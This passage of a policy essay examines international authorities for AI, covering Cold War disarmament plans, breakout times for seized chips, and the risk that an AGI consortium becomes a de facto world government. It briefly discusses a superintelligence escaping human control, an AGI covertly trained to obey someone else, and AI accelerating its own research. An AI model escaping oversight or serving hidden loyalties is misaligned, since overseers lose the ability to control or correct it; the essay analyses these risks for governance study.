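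The most reliable limit has been a rule that new powers need new consent. The atomic agency had to ask each government to accept wider inspections, and the European communities needed a new treaty for each big expansion. The Security Council could define its own remit, and its powers grew fastest. Requiring consent has a drawback for a body meant to keep up with a dangerous technology, since any member could block a necessary change. The 30-day emergency changes in Scher and colleagues' draft AI agreement would reduce that risk. But Security Council members have usually renewed their emergency measures, so a frightened United States and China might well approve most of these changes too.

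Control of money and staff has also helped keep international bodies to their purpose, but mainly when powerful countries had that control. France and the Soviet Union could refuse to pay for peacekeeping, and Liu's evidence suggests that officials drop subjects their leading member no longer cares about. Small countries have no such influence. If the leading member wants the authority to grow, it will use its control of the budget to widen the authority's remit.

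## Would powerful states accept such an authority, and who could make them obey?

A single-technology authority strong enough to stop a great power from breaking its rules would look a lot like a world government, and great powers would be reluctant to join it. A weaker one would depend on them to keep choosing to obey. People who planned for world disarmament between the 1940s and the 1960s spent years on this dilemma. AI makes it harder, because a state with enough chips might gain a forbidden capability much faster than a state that seized an atomic plant in 1946 could have.

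### Niebuhr on force and community

The American theologian Reinhold Niebuhr thought most plans for world government misunderstood force. In "The Illusion of World Government" (*Foreign Affairs*, April 1949), he argued that people cannot create a government just by deciding to have one, and that a government can do little to unite people who do not already form a community. Police can keep order because most citizens obey the law without them. Niebuhr compared the community to a body and the police to one of its arms, which cannot hold the body together if the body is already in pieces.

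He saw some signs of a world community, including trade, a widespread sense of moral duty and the fear of atomic war, but thought them weak. He wrote that peoples had often united against a common enemy, but that there was no recorded case of them uniting because they feared each other. In 1949 the bomb mostly gave Americans and Russians a reason to fear each other.

Niebuhr did not think international order was hopeless. In an article on plans for the postwar peace, Niebuhr (1942) criticised both the idealists who wanted a single world government and the realists who doubted that one was possible. His later argument also has a gap, since many states, including France, built much of their common language and loyalty after kings had united the territory by force. But a global authority that followed this path would have to start with conquest, which a treaty is supposed to avoid.

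A single-technology authority needs less community among its members than a world government does, because they have to agree on only one rule. But it can tolerate less dissent, since a ban on a catastrophic technology could fail because of one country able to build it, while a government can survive many dissenters.

### A world force for disarmament only

Clark and Sohn, the lawyers who published a disarmament plan in 1958, wanted a world force that could deal with such a country but do little else. *Peace*, a guide for American discussion groups (Van Slyck, 1963), describes how it would work. Every country would give up its armed forces and keep only lightly armed police. The United Nations would then have 200,000 to 300,000 full-time soldiers and a reserve of 600,000 to 1.2 million. It would take its first weapons from the disbanded national armies and later make its own. It would also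 keep some nuclear weapons in reserve, in case a government brought out some that it had hidden.

Much of the design was meant to stop any country from capturing the force. Soldiers would join as individual volunteers, mostly from small countries, and no country could supply more than 3% of the troops or of the officers. Because the force would have no national units, governments could not call their units home during a crisis, as several did during the United Nations operation in the Congo in the early 1960s. Five commanders from smaller countries would run the force under a civilian council with no veto. The council would answer to a reformed General Assembly, which, as Baratta explains, the world's people would elect directly.

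The force would have no troops in the twelve largest countries. This would reassure those countries, but they were also the most able to rearm. Van Slyck points out that people would still know how to make nuclear weapons, so countries that had disarmed could rearm quickly if their quarrels were serious enough.

The plan still has supporters. Lopez-Claros, Dahl and Groff (2020), in *Completing the Collective Security Mechanism of the Charter*, propose a larger full-time force of 600,000 to 1.2 million. They estimate that 800,000 soldiers would cost about $150 billion a year, or $21 per person worldwide, compared with the $234 per person that countries now spend on their armed forces. The saving depends on countries disbanding those forces, which would be difficult to achieve.

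### Is enforced disarmament a world government?

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a world government, in its strongest form, as having supreme powers to make laws, carry them out, judge disputes and enforce the results. Clark and Sohn's proposed United Nations would have had all four powers over disarmament. Besides the assembly, the council and the force, it would have had its own reliable revenue and between twenty and forty regional courts to try individuals, including heads of government, who broke the disarmament law.

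The US government came close to proposing something similar. Its disarmament programme, *Freedom From War* (1961), called for countries to eliminate all their weapons except those needed for internal order and for a United Nations peace force. In September 1961 American and Soviet negotiators agreed on principles for general disarmament, including inspections that no country could veto. Baratta says the Cuban missile crisis, President Kennedy's assassination and the Vietnam War then made people forget the agreement.

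In 1962 the political scientist Lincoln Bloomfield published *Arms Control and World Government* and wrote a study for the State Department, *A World Effectively Controlled by the United Nations*. The study counted such a world as having a world government, because the United Nations would have compulsory membership and the means to use force. Whatever the arrangement was called, states would have lost control of their armies, the most vital part of their sovereignty. Bloomfield thought states might accept this over a long period as shared values grew, or much faster after a series of terrible shocks. He also noted that hostility to the Soviet Union made a world government seem impossible, but that the West might lose its main reason for wanting one if the Soviet threat faded.

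Clark and Sohn, according to Van Slyck, assumed that nobody could enforce peace effectively while major national forces existed. If that is also true of a ban on one technology, an authority over atomic energy or AI could enforce its ban on a great power only after that country had given up nearly all its other weapons too. The need for enforcement would then lead to general disarmament, and Bloomfield's conclusion would apply even to an authority meant to leave its members their ordinary armies. Baruch made a similar connection in 1946 when he linked the bomb to other weapons and to war itself.

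### What would the force threaten?

In *Strategic Problems of an International Armed Force* (1963), the economist Thomas Schelling considered how a world force might deal with industrial countries that had once had nuclear weapons. He warned readers not to expect an ideal strategy, since even the great powers had trouble finding a good one for their own armed forces.

Suppose that a disarmed industrial country expels the inspectors and starts to build bombs. The force could threaten to destroy a city. The threat would take few resources and would be frightening, but carrying it out would kill people who had no part in the decision, as Oppenheimer objected in 1946. The government might also doubt that the commanders would kill a million people over a half-built reactor.

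A threat to bomb the reactor itself would be easier to believe. But the force would have to know where the reactor was, and the country could build another one underground. An attack would gain time, but the force might have to repeat it every few years.

Occupying the country would have a more lasting effect, but it takes a lot of soldiers. A common rule of thumb in later American military planning is 20 soldiers for every 1,000 inhabitants. At that rate, Clark and Sohn's force, at its largest and with every reservist called up, could have occupied a country of about 75 million people. Occupying the United States, which had about 180 million people in 1960, would have taken 3.6 million soldiers. An occupation can succeed with far fewer if people cooperate. The Allies held Japan, which had over 70 million people, with under half a million troops, after the Japanese government had surrendered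 and told its people to obey.

The force would also have trouble planning for any of this. Schelling noted that NATO could not acknowledge certain possibilities or plan for them because they were too politically sensitive. Planning would be even harder for a world force, since the countries it most needed to plan against would be its own members. Their delegates would vote on its budget and might expect to see its war plans.

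Schelling did not specify who would command the force. He assumed that it would have a parliament or diplomatic body at the top and an executive below, but left open how much independence its officers would have. He suggested that a distrustful political authority might even appoint generals to command on alternate days, as the Roman senate did during Hannibal's invasion. Dividing command makes a force harder to misuse, but also less likely to win. The Romans suffered their worst defeat of that war, at Cannae, under two commanders who took turns.

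A very small force with nuclear weapons might seem to avoid these problems. *Atoms for Police* (Musto, 2020) describes one that James Conant, the president of Harvard and a senior official in the wartime bomb project, sketched privately in May 1944. An international commission would keep an atomic arsenal in Canada, with an air force and 10,000 men to guard it. The commission could bomb a country that tried to develop its own atomic weapons. The guards could bomb any member that tried to seize the arsenal, even Canada or the United States.

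Conant's commission could have coerced a great power without a large army and with few of the other features of a government. But by October 1945 he was worried that some leader or ideology might capture the small group in charge of the bomb, which he told Clark in a letter was "obviously an ideal weapon" for an international force. Preventing that would take independent courts, some form of representation and close control of the budget, which would make the commission much more like a government. An authority can therefore be small and still coerce a great power, but it is hard to see how a small one could be protected from capture.

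American officials considered arming the United Nations with nuclear weapons several times between 1945 and 1962 and always decided against it. According to Musto, the Truman administration doubted that the new organisation could handle such a force and wanted to keep the American monopoly. In 1956 Harold Stassen, President Eisenhower's disarmament adviser, suggested arming the United Nations while letting the existing nuclear powers keep their own arsenals. That would have been easier for those states to accept, but it would have given the United Nations little power over them.

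### Leaving force to the members

States have never agreed to create a dominant world force, so international bodies have had to rely on their members' forces. In 1919, the American and British delegations rejected a French proposal for a League of Nations army. Lopez-Claros and colleagues report that President Wilson thought Americans would not accept foreign inspection of their armed forces. Under the United Nations Charter, countries were supposed to sign agreements to keep troops ready for the Security Council, but none ever did.

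Two crises in the autumn of 1956 show how much enforcement depends on the strongest countries. Britain and France joined Israel in invading Egypt and used their Security Council vetoes to block calls for a ceasefire. The General Assembly then sent a lightly armed force of never many more than 6,000 soldiers. Britain and France had already promised to leave, largely under financial pressure from the United States, so the force did not push anyone out. In the same weeks the Soviet Union crushed a revolt in Hungary, and the United Nations sent no force there. A much stronger country can make a permanent member of the Security Council obey, but no one could do this to a superpower.

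Great powers keep many agreements without being forced to. *Cold War to Code War* (2024), an article by ControlAI, which campaigns for limits on AI, recommends the American-Soviet missile agreements of the 1970s as a model because each country could use its own satellites and other equipment to check on the other. Those agreements needed no authority to punish a violator, because if one side had built extra missiles, the other would have seen them and built more too. But the agreements left both arsenals in place. In the same decade the Soviet Union signed the treaty banning biological weapons and then secretly ran an enormous programme to make them, which satellites could not easily expose.

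Members could also attack a violator's facilities. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, and Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. Neither Iraq nor Iran had a nuclear weapon. American officials discussed attacking China's nuclear programme before its first test in 1964, but decided against it. Nobody has launched a comparable attack on the weapons plants of a country that already had a working nuclear arsenal. Bombing a data centre in the United States or China would risk nuclear war. The threat might still deter a government that was unsure how its rivals would respond to a violation, but those rivals would also be risking nuclear war.

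The draft AI agreement by Scher and colleagues relies on its members to enforce it. They think that a sufficiently worried coalition led by the United States and China could persuade or force nearly every other country to stop, which is plausible given the two countries' economic and military power. Nearly every country would have to stop for a pause to last. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause alone might gain only about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a pause by both countries might gain a couple of years before someone else did. But if either the United States or China broke the agreement, only the other could make it comply.

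An authority that depends on the great powers' consent therefore has some chance of working, as long as those powers can detect a violation in time to respond before the violator gains much.

### From a year to 23 days

Breakout time is the time a state needs to gain the forbidden capability once it openly breaks the rules. Under the 1946 plan, a state that seized an atomic plant was meant to need at least a year, and the strategic balance of plants depended on that delay.

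A state that had agreed to stop large AI training runs might still have the chips for them. Suppose it took control of 100,000 H100s. Each does about 10¹⁵ operations a second, so at half their maximum speed they would together do 5 × 10¹⁹ a second. At that rate, a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP, which was large by 2025 standards though not the largest, would take 2 million seconds, or 23 days.

A seizure on that scale is realistic. Elon Musk's company xAI had 100,000 H100s at one site in Memphis in 2024. Several companies then planned sites for 2026 with about a gigawatt of power each, enough for roughly 700,000 H100s. Such a site would finish the same run in a little over three days. It would need 33 days for a run of 10²⁷ FLOP, the limit in Forethought's plan, while 100,000 H100s would need almost eight months. Newer chips do more work for the same electricity, so the real times could be shorter.

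| What the violator starts with | What it does | Approximate time |
|---|---|---|
| A licensed power station under the 1946 plan | Makes a small number of bombs | 2 to 3 years |
| One of the Atomic Development Authority's own plants | Makes a significant number of bombs | A year or more |
| 100,000 H100s | Trains a model with 10²⁶ FLOP | 23 days |
| A gigawatt site with 700,000 H100s | Trains a model with 10²⁶ FLOP | 3 days |
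| A finished model | Copies it over a fast connection | Minutes |

The AI figures include only computing time. Developers also have to prepare data and software, recover from failures and improve the model after its main training run. More importantly, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP is no longer exceptional, and nobody knows how large a run would produce superintelligence, or whether size alone would be enough. The 23 days are how long it would take to repeat a large training run from 2025. The breakout time for superintelligence could be years, though better training methods would shorten it.

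Copying a finished model is much faster. A connection that carries 10 gigabits a second could copy a model with a trillion one-byte weights in about 13 minutes. A state that stole the model would not have to train it and would need only enough chips to run it. The better an AGI consortium's models became, the more a thief could immediately gain, whereas a successful ban would leave no such model to steal. Forethought's plan to divide the key to the weights among members would make theft harder, but not impossible.

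The 1946 balance would be much less reassuring with such short times. If rivals took a month to respond, an aggressor that needed only 23 days would finish before they began. Rivals with their own chips could still train similar models soon afterwards. A lead of a few weeks would be decisive only if the new model could quickly prevent them from catching up, for example by disabling their computers or greatly accelerating the aggressor's AI research. Whether a model could do that in a few weeks matters more than the exact length of the training run.

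International bodies can sometimes act within 23 days. In 1960 the United Nations had fourteen battalions in the Congo within eight days of a request for help, according to Van Slyck. But the Congolese government had invited them, and they were not there to fight a great power. A data centre is a large target that cannot move, so another country could attack it within hours if its leaders had already decided to. They might have to decide before they knew whether the data centre had been seized to build superintelligence or in a dispute over who controlled it.

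Scher and colleagues consider the objection that allowing chips to exist would let a violator break out of the agreement too quickly. They say a violator might need a decade or more to rebuild if governments dismantled the chips and the factories that make them. They chose to keep the chips so that people could go on using existing AI, and they hope that good monitoring and a firm will to enforce the rules would be enough. Dismantling the chips would give other countries far more time to respond, but it would also make governments much less willing to sign.

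### Where governments stood in late 2026

The American and Chinese governments were talking about AI risks by late 2026 but were far from creating an authority. After a September summit, the United States announced a regular dialogue with China and a channel for reporting AI incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. President Trump and President Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. According to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, and the Chinese account said that AI should stay under human control.

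Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said the two leaders had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America noted that no written statement from the talks included this agreement. Even if both countries kept such a promise, it would limit only how their armies use AI, and each government could still train any AI system it wanted.

On 19 November Trump told foreign leaders that the United States opposed "any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg. His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had likewise rejected efforts by international bodies to establish central control of AI when he spoke to the Security Council in September 2025. Earlier in November, however, Trump had said that he did not mind guardrails, provided they did not leave the United States far behind China. That condition leaves some room for an agreement that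 binds both countries equally, but very little for an authority that could overrule Washington.

China has been friendlier to international institutions. In July 2025 it proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, with headquarters in Shanghai, to coordinate rules and help poorer countries use AI. But this organization would not own the most advanced models or stop China from building them, so China's support for it is weak evidence that China would accept inspectors in its data centres.

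Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that neither country was worried enough about superintelligence to halt its development. They suggested beginning with modest measures to build confidence and adding stronger ones as concern grew. The dialogue and the incident channel could be first steps. Arms control has often developed gradually, but chips and algorithms improve every year, so the agreement would have to become more intrusive just to achieve the same result.

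### Giving up what matters most

A government that joined an AI authority might give up a large military advantage, much of its future economic growth and control over some of its most valuable companies. ControlAI argues that giving up sovereignty in arms control is "largely symbolic", but these losses would be far more than that. ControlAI is right that verification can make the sacrifice less politically damaging, because a leader who can check on a rival finds it easier to defend an agreement at home.

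A narrow remit makes consent easier because states keep control of everything else, but this helps less when the technology affects nearly everything else. A government might let international bodies regulate its fishing, shipping and air traffic more readily than it would give up control of AI alone. The leading country would also have the most to lose. The United States was in that position with the bomb in 1946, and it was ahead in AI when Scher and colleagues estimated a six-month gap.

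States might accept an authority over AI more readily than one over the atomic bomb. The bomb mainly threatens its owner's enemies, so in 1946 each country could reasonably want one. If no one could control superintelligence, as Scher and colleagues fear, it would also threaten the country that built it. A country would then lose nothing worth having by giving it up, and superintelligence would be closer to the common enemy that Niebuhr thought could unite peoples.

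Whether the United States and China would accept such an authority depends on whether leaders in both countries believe superintelligence is dangerous. A leader who thinks it can probably be controlled will see a treaty as giving up a great prize, and will suspect the other side of wanting it. If the two countries could detect cheating early, they would not need to trust each other's intentions, but both would still have to fear the technology more than they feared falling behind. Even then, fear of superintelligence would justify giving up only work that might lead to it. Scher and colleagues' limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would also stop many ordinary improvements in AI, and governments would have to accept that loss for as long as the ban lasted.

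## Could a monopoly on AGI turn into a world government?

Existing international bodies depend on governments for soldiers, money and courts, but a consortium that built AGI might stop needing governments for these. In January 2026 William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar of Forethought argued that the first project to build AGI could become a de facto world government, even if its founders only meant to develop a technology together.

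They argue that the project's governing board would probably decide what the AGI obeys. If the AGI helped build better AI quickly enough, the project would gain a lead that nobody else could close. From then on, the board would decide what happened to the world, and it would follow its charter only if it chose to.

### Whom the AGI would obey

AI companies train their models to follow a written description of how to behave, sometimes called a constitution. Somebody has to write it, interpret it in unclear cases and amend it. MacAskill and Hadshar expect the board to make the final decisions on all three, which would give it control of the AGI and any later systems the AGI helped to build.

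They assume that developers can make an AGI obey anyone. If developers can't, a superintelligence that escaped human control might itself become the world's ruler, as Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) point out in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*.

If developers can control an AGI, they don't have to give the board final authority over it. They could train it to refuse orders outside the consortium's remit, and the charter could require a court or the members' parliaments to approve any change to that training. But the board would run the computers, so outsiders would need to check that the model in use was the one they had approved, and that nobody had secretly trained it to be loyal to someone else. Nobody can yet do this reliably.

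An obedient AGI would also remove a check that is rarely written into charters, which is that a director needs staff to cooperate. The atomic authority's engineers could have refused an illegal order, reported it to a newspaper or quit. A director with a million copies of an AGI would need the cooperation of far fewer people. This part of the argument is strong, and it does not depend on superintelligence.

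### How fast AI is speeding up AI research

The second premise is that AGI would lead quickly to superintelligence through an "intelligence explosion", in which each generation of AI systems designs a better one. There was little direct evidence about this until 2026.

Between August and October 2026, METR, an organisation that tests the abilities of AI models, spent 11 weeks studying the AI company Anthropic, examining internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it did before October 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. METR's estimate of the speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending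 on the method of analysis, and falls to 1.4 times if it includes other companies' models.

Doubling the overall pace of AI progress takes much more than doubling researchers' labour. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reasons that progress comes partly from more computing power, which has not sped up, so better methods must be arriving two to three times as fast. Finding those methods takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, labour must increase four to nine times, the square of the speedup in methods. She raises this to about ten because ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. The figure is very uncertain, but Anthropic's staff informally report a similar gain of about twelve times. If the acceleration compounds, a simple extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year.

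*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) describes the usual model of compounding AI progress, in which AI's capability *A* grows at the rate *kA^r*, where *k* is a constant. If *r* is 1, growth is exponential. If *r* is greater than 1, growth keeps accelerating until something outside the model stops it. In one version, AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips, and *r* equals 1 + λ − β, where λ measures how much extra labour adds to research and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.4, *r* is 1.2 and growth is faster than exponential. If the values are swapped, *r* is 0.8 and growth is slower than exponential.

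Ord adds that such models leave out the generation time, the time one generation of AI takes to produce the next. If it stayed at three months, there would be only four generations a year, however large each improvement was. If the first generation took three months and each later one took half as long as the one before, an unlimited number would fit into six months. Training runs and experiments take time, so the generation time would probably stop shrinking at some point. The longer each generation still took, the more chance other countries would have to respond.

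Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, calls the METR study strong evidence that full automation of AI research is near, but only moderate evidence for an intelligence explosion. A doubling in the pace of AI progress without faster growth in computing power rules out the view that scarce chips would cancel almost any gain from extra labour. But a shortage of chips for experiments could still slow progress later.

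Much of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a "growing chasm" between these tasks and open-ended work. In their first tests, expert reviewers clearly rejected research papers by AI agents. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) find that the abilities models need for AI research are improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure, so these rejections may soon be out of date. The evidence from 2026 makes a very fast acceleration much easier to believe, but it does not yet show that one would continue to superintelligence.

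### From a lead to control

Even very fast progress would give the consortium control only if others could not keep up. Ord notes that self-improvement widens the gap between a leading system and a rival a few months behind. If a rival follows the same path six months later and the leader advances at twice the old pace, the rival lacks what used to be a year of progress. At ten times the old pace, it lacks five years' worth, so the leader can do much more with the same six-month lead.

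MacAskill and Hadshar suggest that the leader in AGI might automate more than 99% of the economy, build an army very quickly and disarm every other military power without bloodshed. They call this speculative. Rendall and colleagues report several doubts. The political scientist James Fearon argues that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even from a superintelligence, and other analysts expect spies to make any lead short-lived. New inventions also have to be manufactured and adopted by armies before they change the balance of power.

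A rival could also act before the lead became decisive. MacAskill and Hadshar think a private company is the least likely kind of project to become a world government, because its own government could watch it and take it over. Other countries could pressure a project run by one government by threatening war or withholding chipmaking equipment. An international consortium would be harder to stop, because it would include more of the strong countries and perhaps the entire chip supply chain. So although bringing in more governments would strengthen a project's internal checks, it would leave outsiders less able to stop it.

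If the consortium gained a decisive lead, it could still keep its promises. It might publish its models or give copies to political leaders. But it would have both of the powers in Bostrom's definition of a singleton, so the other governments would depend on its goodwill.

The argument is sound if its premises are true. The weakest premise is that the lead would become decisive before anyone could respond. MacAskill and Hadshar claim only that nobody can rule out a fast, sustained and concentrated explosion. If a monopoly is meant to last for years, that possibility is reason enough to plan for such an explosion.

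### What a captor would get

The three kinds of authority would be worth very different amounts to a government or a group of officials that seized one.

Whoever captured the Atomic Development Authority would have controlled the world's uranium and plants scattered among rival countries. They could have cut off fuel to power stations and, if the host governments let them, made bombs after a year or so. They might have frightened governments into surrender with those bombs, but to rule the world they would also have needed soldiers, police and administrators to do things like collect taxes and find dissidents.

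Anyone who captured the council in the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would learn where the chips were and what leading researchers were doing, and could decide which training runs to allow. At worst, they could stop everyone else's research while secretly continuing their own, which would turn the ban into a monopoly. But they would still have to build a superintelligence, and the American and Chinese intelligence services would both be looking for signs of it. The existing models, which the agreement leaves in use, would be less valuable to control, though their value grows with every year before the ban begins.

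Anyone who captured the AGI consortium would already have a single system that could design weapons, break into computers, write propaganda, watch a population and do the work of a civil service. Even an AGI far short of superintelligence would do some of the work of the loyal staff that a captor of the atomic authority would have lacked.

The consortium would not need to widen its remit for this to happen. Caplan's imagined environmental agency would have to take over one area of policy after another, and governments could object each time. The consortium's remit could remain "the development of AGI" forever, while its power grew because AGI did work in every field.

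### Several governments and their votes

MacAskill and Hadshar propose several safeguards, and stress that they consider only the danger of creating a world government by accident. Other considerations might support the opposite conclusion.

The most important safeguard is to put several governments in charge. In one simple model, each country's leader has a 20% chance of trying to make the project autocratic. If four leaders had to cooperate, the chance that all four would try is 0.2⁴, or 0.16%. That figure is correct for a group of exactly four, but in a group of seven equal members, any four would form a majority, and there are 35 possible groups of four. The chance that at least four of the seven leaders would try is about 3.3%, roughly twenty times higher.

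Now suppose there are five equal members, each with an independent 10% chance of turning autocratic. The chance of exactly three doing so is 10 × 0.1³ × 0.9², or 0.81%. Adding the chances of four and five brings the total to about 0.9%, much less than the 10% for a single country. The benefit depends heavily on equal votes and on independence:

| Who has to turn autocratic | Chance |
|---|---|
| Any three of five equal members, with independent risks | 0.9% |
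| Any three of five equal members, with half of each one's risk coming from a shared crisis | 5% |
| One member with more than half the votes | 10% |
| That member and at least five of eight others, with independent risks | 0.004% |

For the second row, suppose there is a 5% chance of a crisis that turns all five countries autocratic together. Each country's total risk is still 10%, but the risk to the group is almost six times higher. Mass unemployment or a terrorist attack involving AI, for example, could push many governments towards emergency rule at once.

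The third row resembles ordinary decisions in Forethought's planned consortium, where the United States would have a majority. The last row adds the rule that two-thirds of the nine founders must agree to major decisions, which lowers the risk to at most about 1 in 23,000. Leaving this rule out of the draft treaty, as Forethought did, would therefore be a serious mistake.

These figures only cover how members would vote, and a government that had turned autocratic might ignore the result. It might also bully democratic members into supporting it, especially if most of them relied on it for defence. If the 10% risk applied to each decade, a single country would have a 41% chance of turning autocratic within fifty years. Having several governments in charge therefore gives less protection than the arithmetic suggests, though it is still better than relying on one.

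### Fixed weights and a coalition of democracies

MacAskill and Hadshar would fix each country's votes in advance, because AGI might let a country raise its population very quickly, for example by creating digital citizens. Under one person, one vote, the country that did this fastest could take over. They also reject one country, one vote, because it would give small countries far too much power for their size and the United States would be unlikely to accept it. They acknowledge that fixed votes may become very unfair as real populations change.

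They would also limit the founding group to democracies. In a survey covering 24 countries, 64% of respondents approved of government by a strong leader or by the armed forces, compared with 31% in the countries most likely to join. They argue that moving from one ruler to a coalition representing hundreds of millions of people would add far more diversity of moral views than moving from that coalition to the whole world.

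The survey gives this only modest support, because it asked about opinions and 31% is still nearly a third of the population. The point about diversity is stronger, but it shows only that a coalition is preferable to a dictator. It gives the billions of people left out no reason to accept the coalition's rule.

### An interim charter and promises to outsiders

MacAskill and Hadshar want the project's first charter to be temporary, partly because designing a government for a world with AGI is very hard and AGI might help with it. But Forethought's draft treaty allows up to five years after AGI for new terms, which may be too late for the weaker members. If AI research were going ten times as fast by then, five years would bring fifty years' worth of research at the old pace. It would be safer to require new terms before the project built a system able to do most AI research by itself, while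 every member still had something to withhold.

For the other safeguard, MacAskill and Hadshar want to give countries outside the project large benefits and credible assurances that it will respect their sovereignty. Without these, those countries might fear a world government enough to steal the model, cut corners on safety in a race to catch up, or attack the data centres. Rendall and colleagues warn that fear of a first strike could make states quick to act in a crisis even if the fear were unjustified.

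The benefits are easier to provide than the assurances. A country can believe a promise if breaking it would hurt whoever made it, but a project with a decisive lead could break its promises with little harm to itself. Rendall and colleagues mention that AGI might help countries make binding commitments. The project could, for instance, train its AGI to refuse to attack any country, and let outsiders inspect the training. Outsiders would again need a way to verify what the AGI would obey. Until someone finds one, they would do better to get chips and working models early than to accept a promise of benefits later.

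### Is the alternative more authoritarian?

Scher and colleagues accept that an authoritarian government could misuse the tools of their proposed ban, which include centralised data centres, monitored training and records of researchers' activities. They reply that unrestricted development carries "far greater authoritarianism risk" because a private company would probably build the first superintelligence with little public oversight, and one to ten people might control it. They argue that the ban would prevent this and give governments time to build better institutions.

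METR's work at Anthropic supports part of this reply. The company let outsiders examine its research, which many companies would not do. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. But Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from the review, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that publishing it could help competitors. The public therefore had to take much of METR's case on trust.

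The estimate of one to ten people is harder to defend. MacAskill and Hadshar expect a government to take over any company that comes close to AGI. That could leave more people in control, or only a president. Several companies might also reach AGI at about the same time, which would make it harder for any of them to dominate the others.

This reply is also in some tension with the main case for the ban. Scher and colleagues think that developers are not on course to learn how to control a superintelligence. If they are right, unrestricted development would most likely lead to a superintelligence that nobody controls, which would be a catastrophe but not a human dictatorship. Suppose there is a 50% chance that someone builds superintelligence in the next twenty years, and a 20% chance that its builders can control it. The chance of a dictatorship based on superintelligence is then at most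 10%. The ban could still be worthwhile, but mainly because it might prevent an uncontrolled superintelligence, which has a 40% chance in this example.

The ban carries a different kind of risk. Surveillance of researchers would begin at once and might last for decades, under two governments, one of which is already authoritarian. But it would cover thousands or tens of thousands of specialists rather than whole populations, at least while dangerous training needed large numbers of chips. If research kept making training cheaper, the monitoring would have to cover more people, and the ban would compare less favourably.

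On balance, the reply is convincing if the alternative is a fast race with one clear winner, because a list of researchers is much less dangerous in the wrong hands than a superintelligence. It is less convincing if progress is slow and many companies stay close together. It also supports a ban much more strongly than a consortium. A consortium would build the superintelligence that makes concentrated power dangerous, so its defenders have to rely on its members to govern it better than a company or a single government would.

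### Making society harder to hurt

Some critics think both plans start from the wrong idea. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that governments should reject nonproliferation, meaning attempts to keep powerful AI in a few hands. They recommend making society more resilient, meaning better at preventing shocks from doing harm and at recovering when they do.

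Narayanan and Kapoor see a conflict between protecting people from an uncontrollable superintelligence, which would require central control of AI, and protecting them from terrorists, monopolies and would-be autocrats, which requires spreading power out, often by making strong AI widely available. They worry more about the second group of dangers, and admit that the measures they favour could make a superintelligence harder to contain.

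The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention* questions whether nonproliferation can work, calling it "brittle" because it relies on a single chokepoint. Nuclear controls could focus on enriched uranium, but the methods for building AI are widely known, and adversaries can match the best models within months. To keep up, governments would have to restrict freely downloadable models, then approve each new release, and perhaps control where researchers could travel. If someone then found a much cheaper way to train models, the controls would fail and society would be unprepared.

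Kapoor and Narayanan take most of their examples of resilience from computer security. Programs that find security flaws have outperformed unaided humans for years, and anyone can download them. Defenders used them to fix their own software, and companies paid people who reported flaws. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that the early years were painful, when teenagers could shut down major websites. For biological attacks, they suggest better screening of orders for synthetic DNA and closer tracking of dangerous materials, which would help whether or not the attacker had used AI.

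Resilience would do good even if fears of superintelligence proved wrong, and it needs no world authority. Training the strongest models still requires scarce chips, so the claim that AI has no physical bottleneck is overstated, although cheaper training methods are weakening that bottleneck.

Scher and colleagues answer that some harms are too great for society to absorb. An attack may be much cheaper than any defence against it, as may be true of some biological weapons. Even if defences eventually work, attackers may have an advantage until hospitals and power companies can repair their systems. A superintelligence might also invent kinds of weapon that nobody had prepared for. Scher and colleagues think it overwhelmingly likely that at least one new technology will be both catastrophic and too difficult to defend against. That is too confident for a prediction about unknown inventions,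 but a policy of recovering afterwards would fail if even one such technology appeared.

Resilience also has both advantages and drawbacks as a safeguard against an accidental world government. If many countries had strong AI of their own, it would be harder for a single project to gain a decisive lead. But if AI self-improvement became explosive, models a few months old might offer little protection. Spreading the best models more widely would also give more people the chance to start the explosion.

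Both sides could agree on some measures. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend early warning systems, mandatory accident reporting and legal protection for whistleblowers, however AI develops. An AGI consortium would need all three, especially the whistleblower protection, because its employees might be the first to learn that someone had changed what the AGI obeyed.
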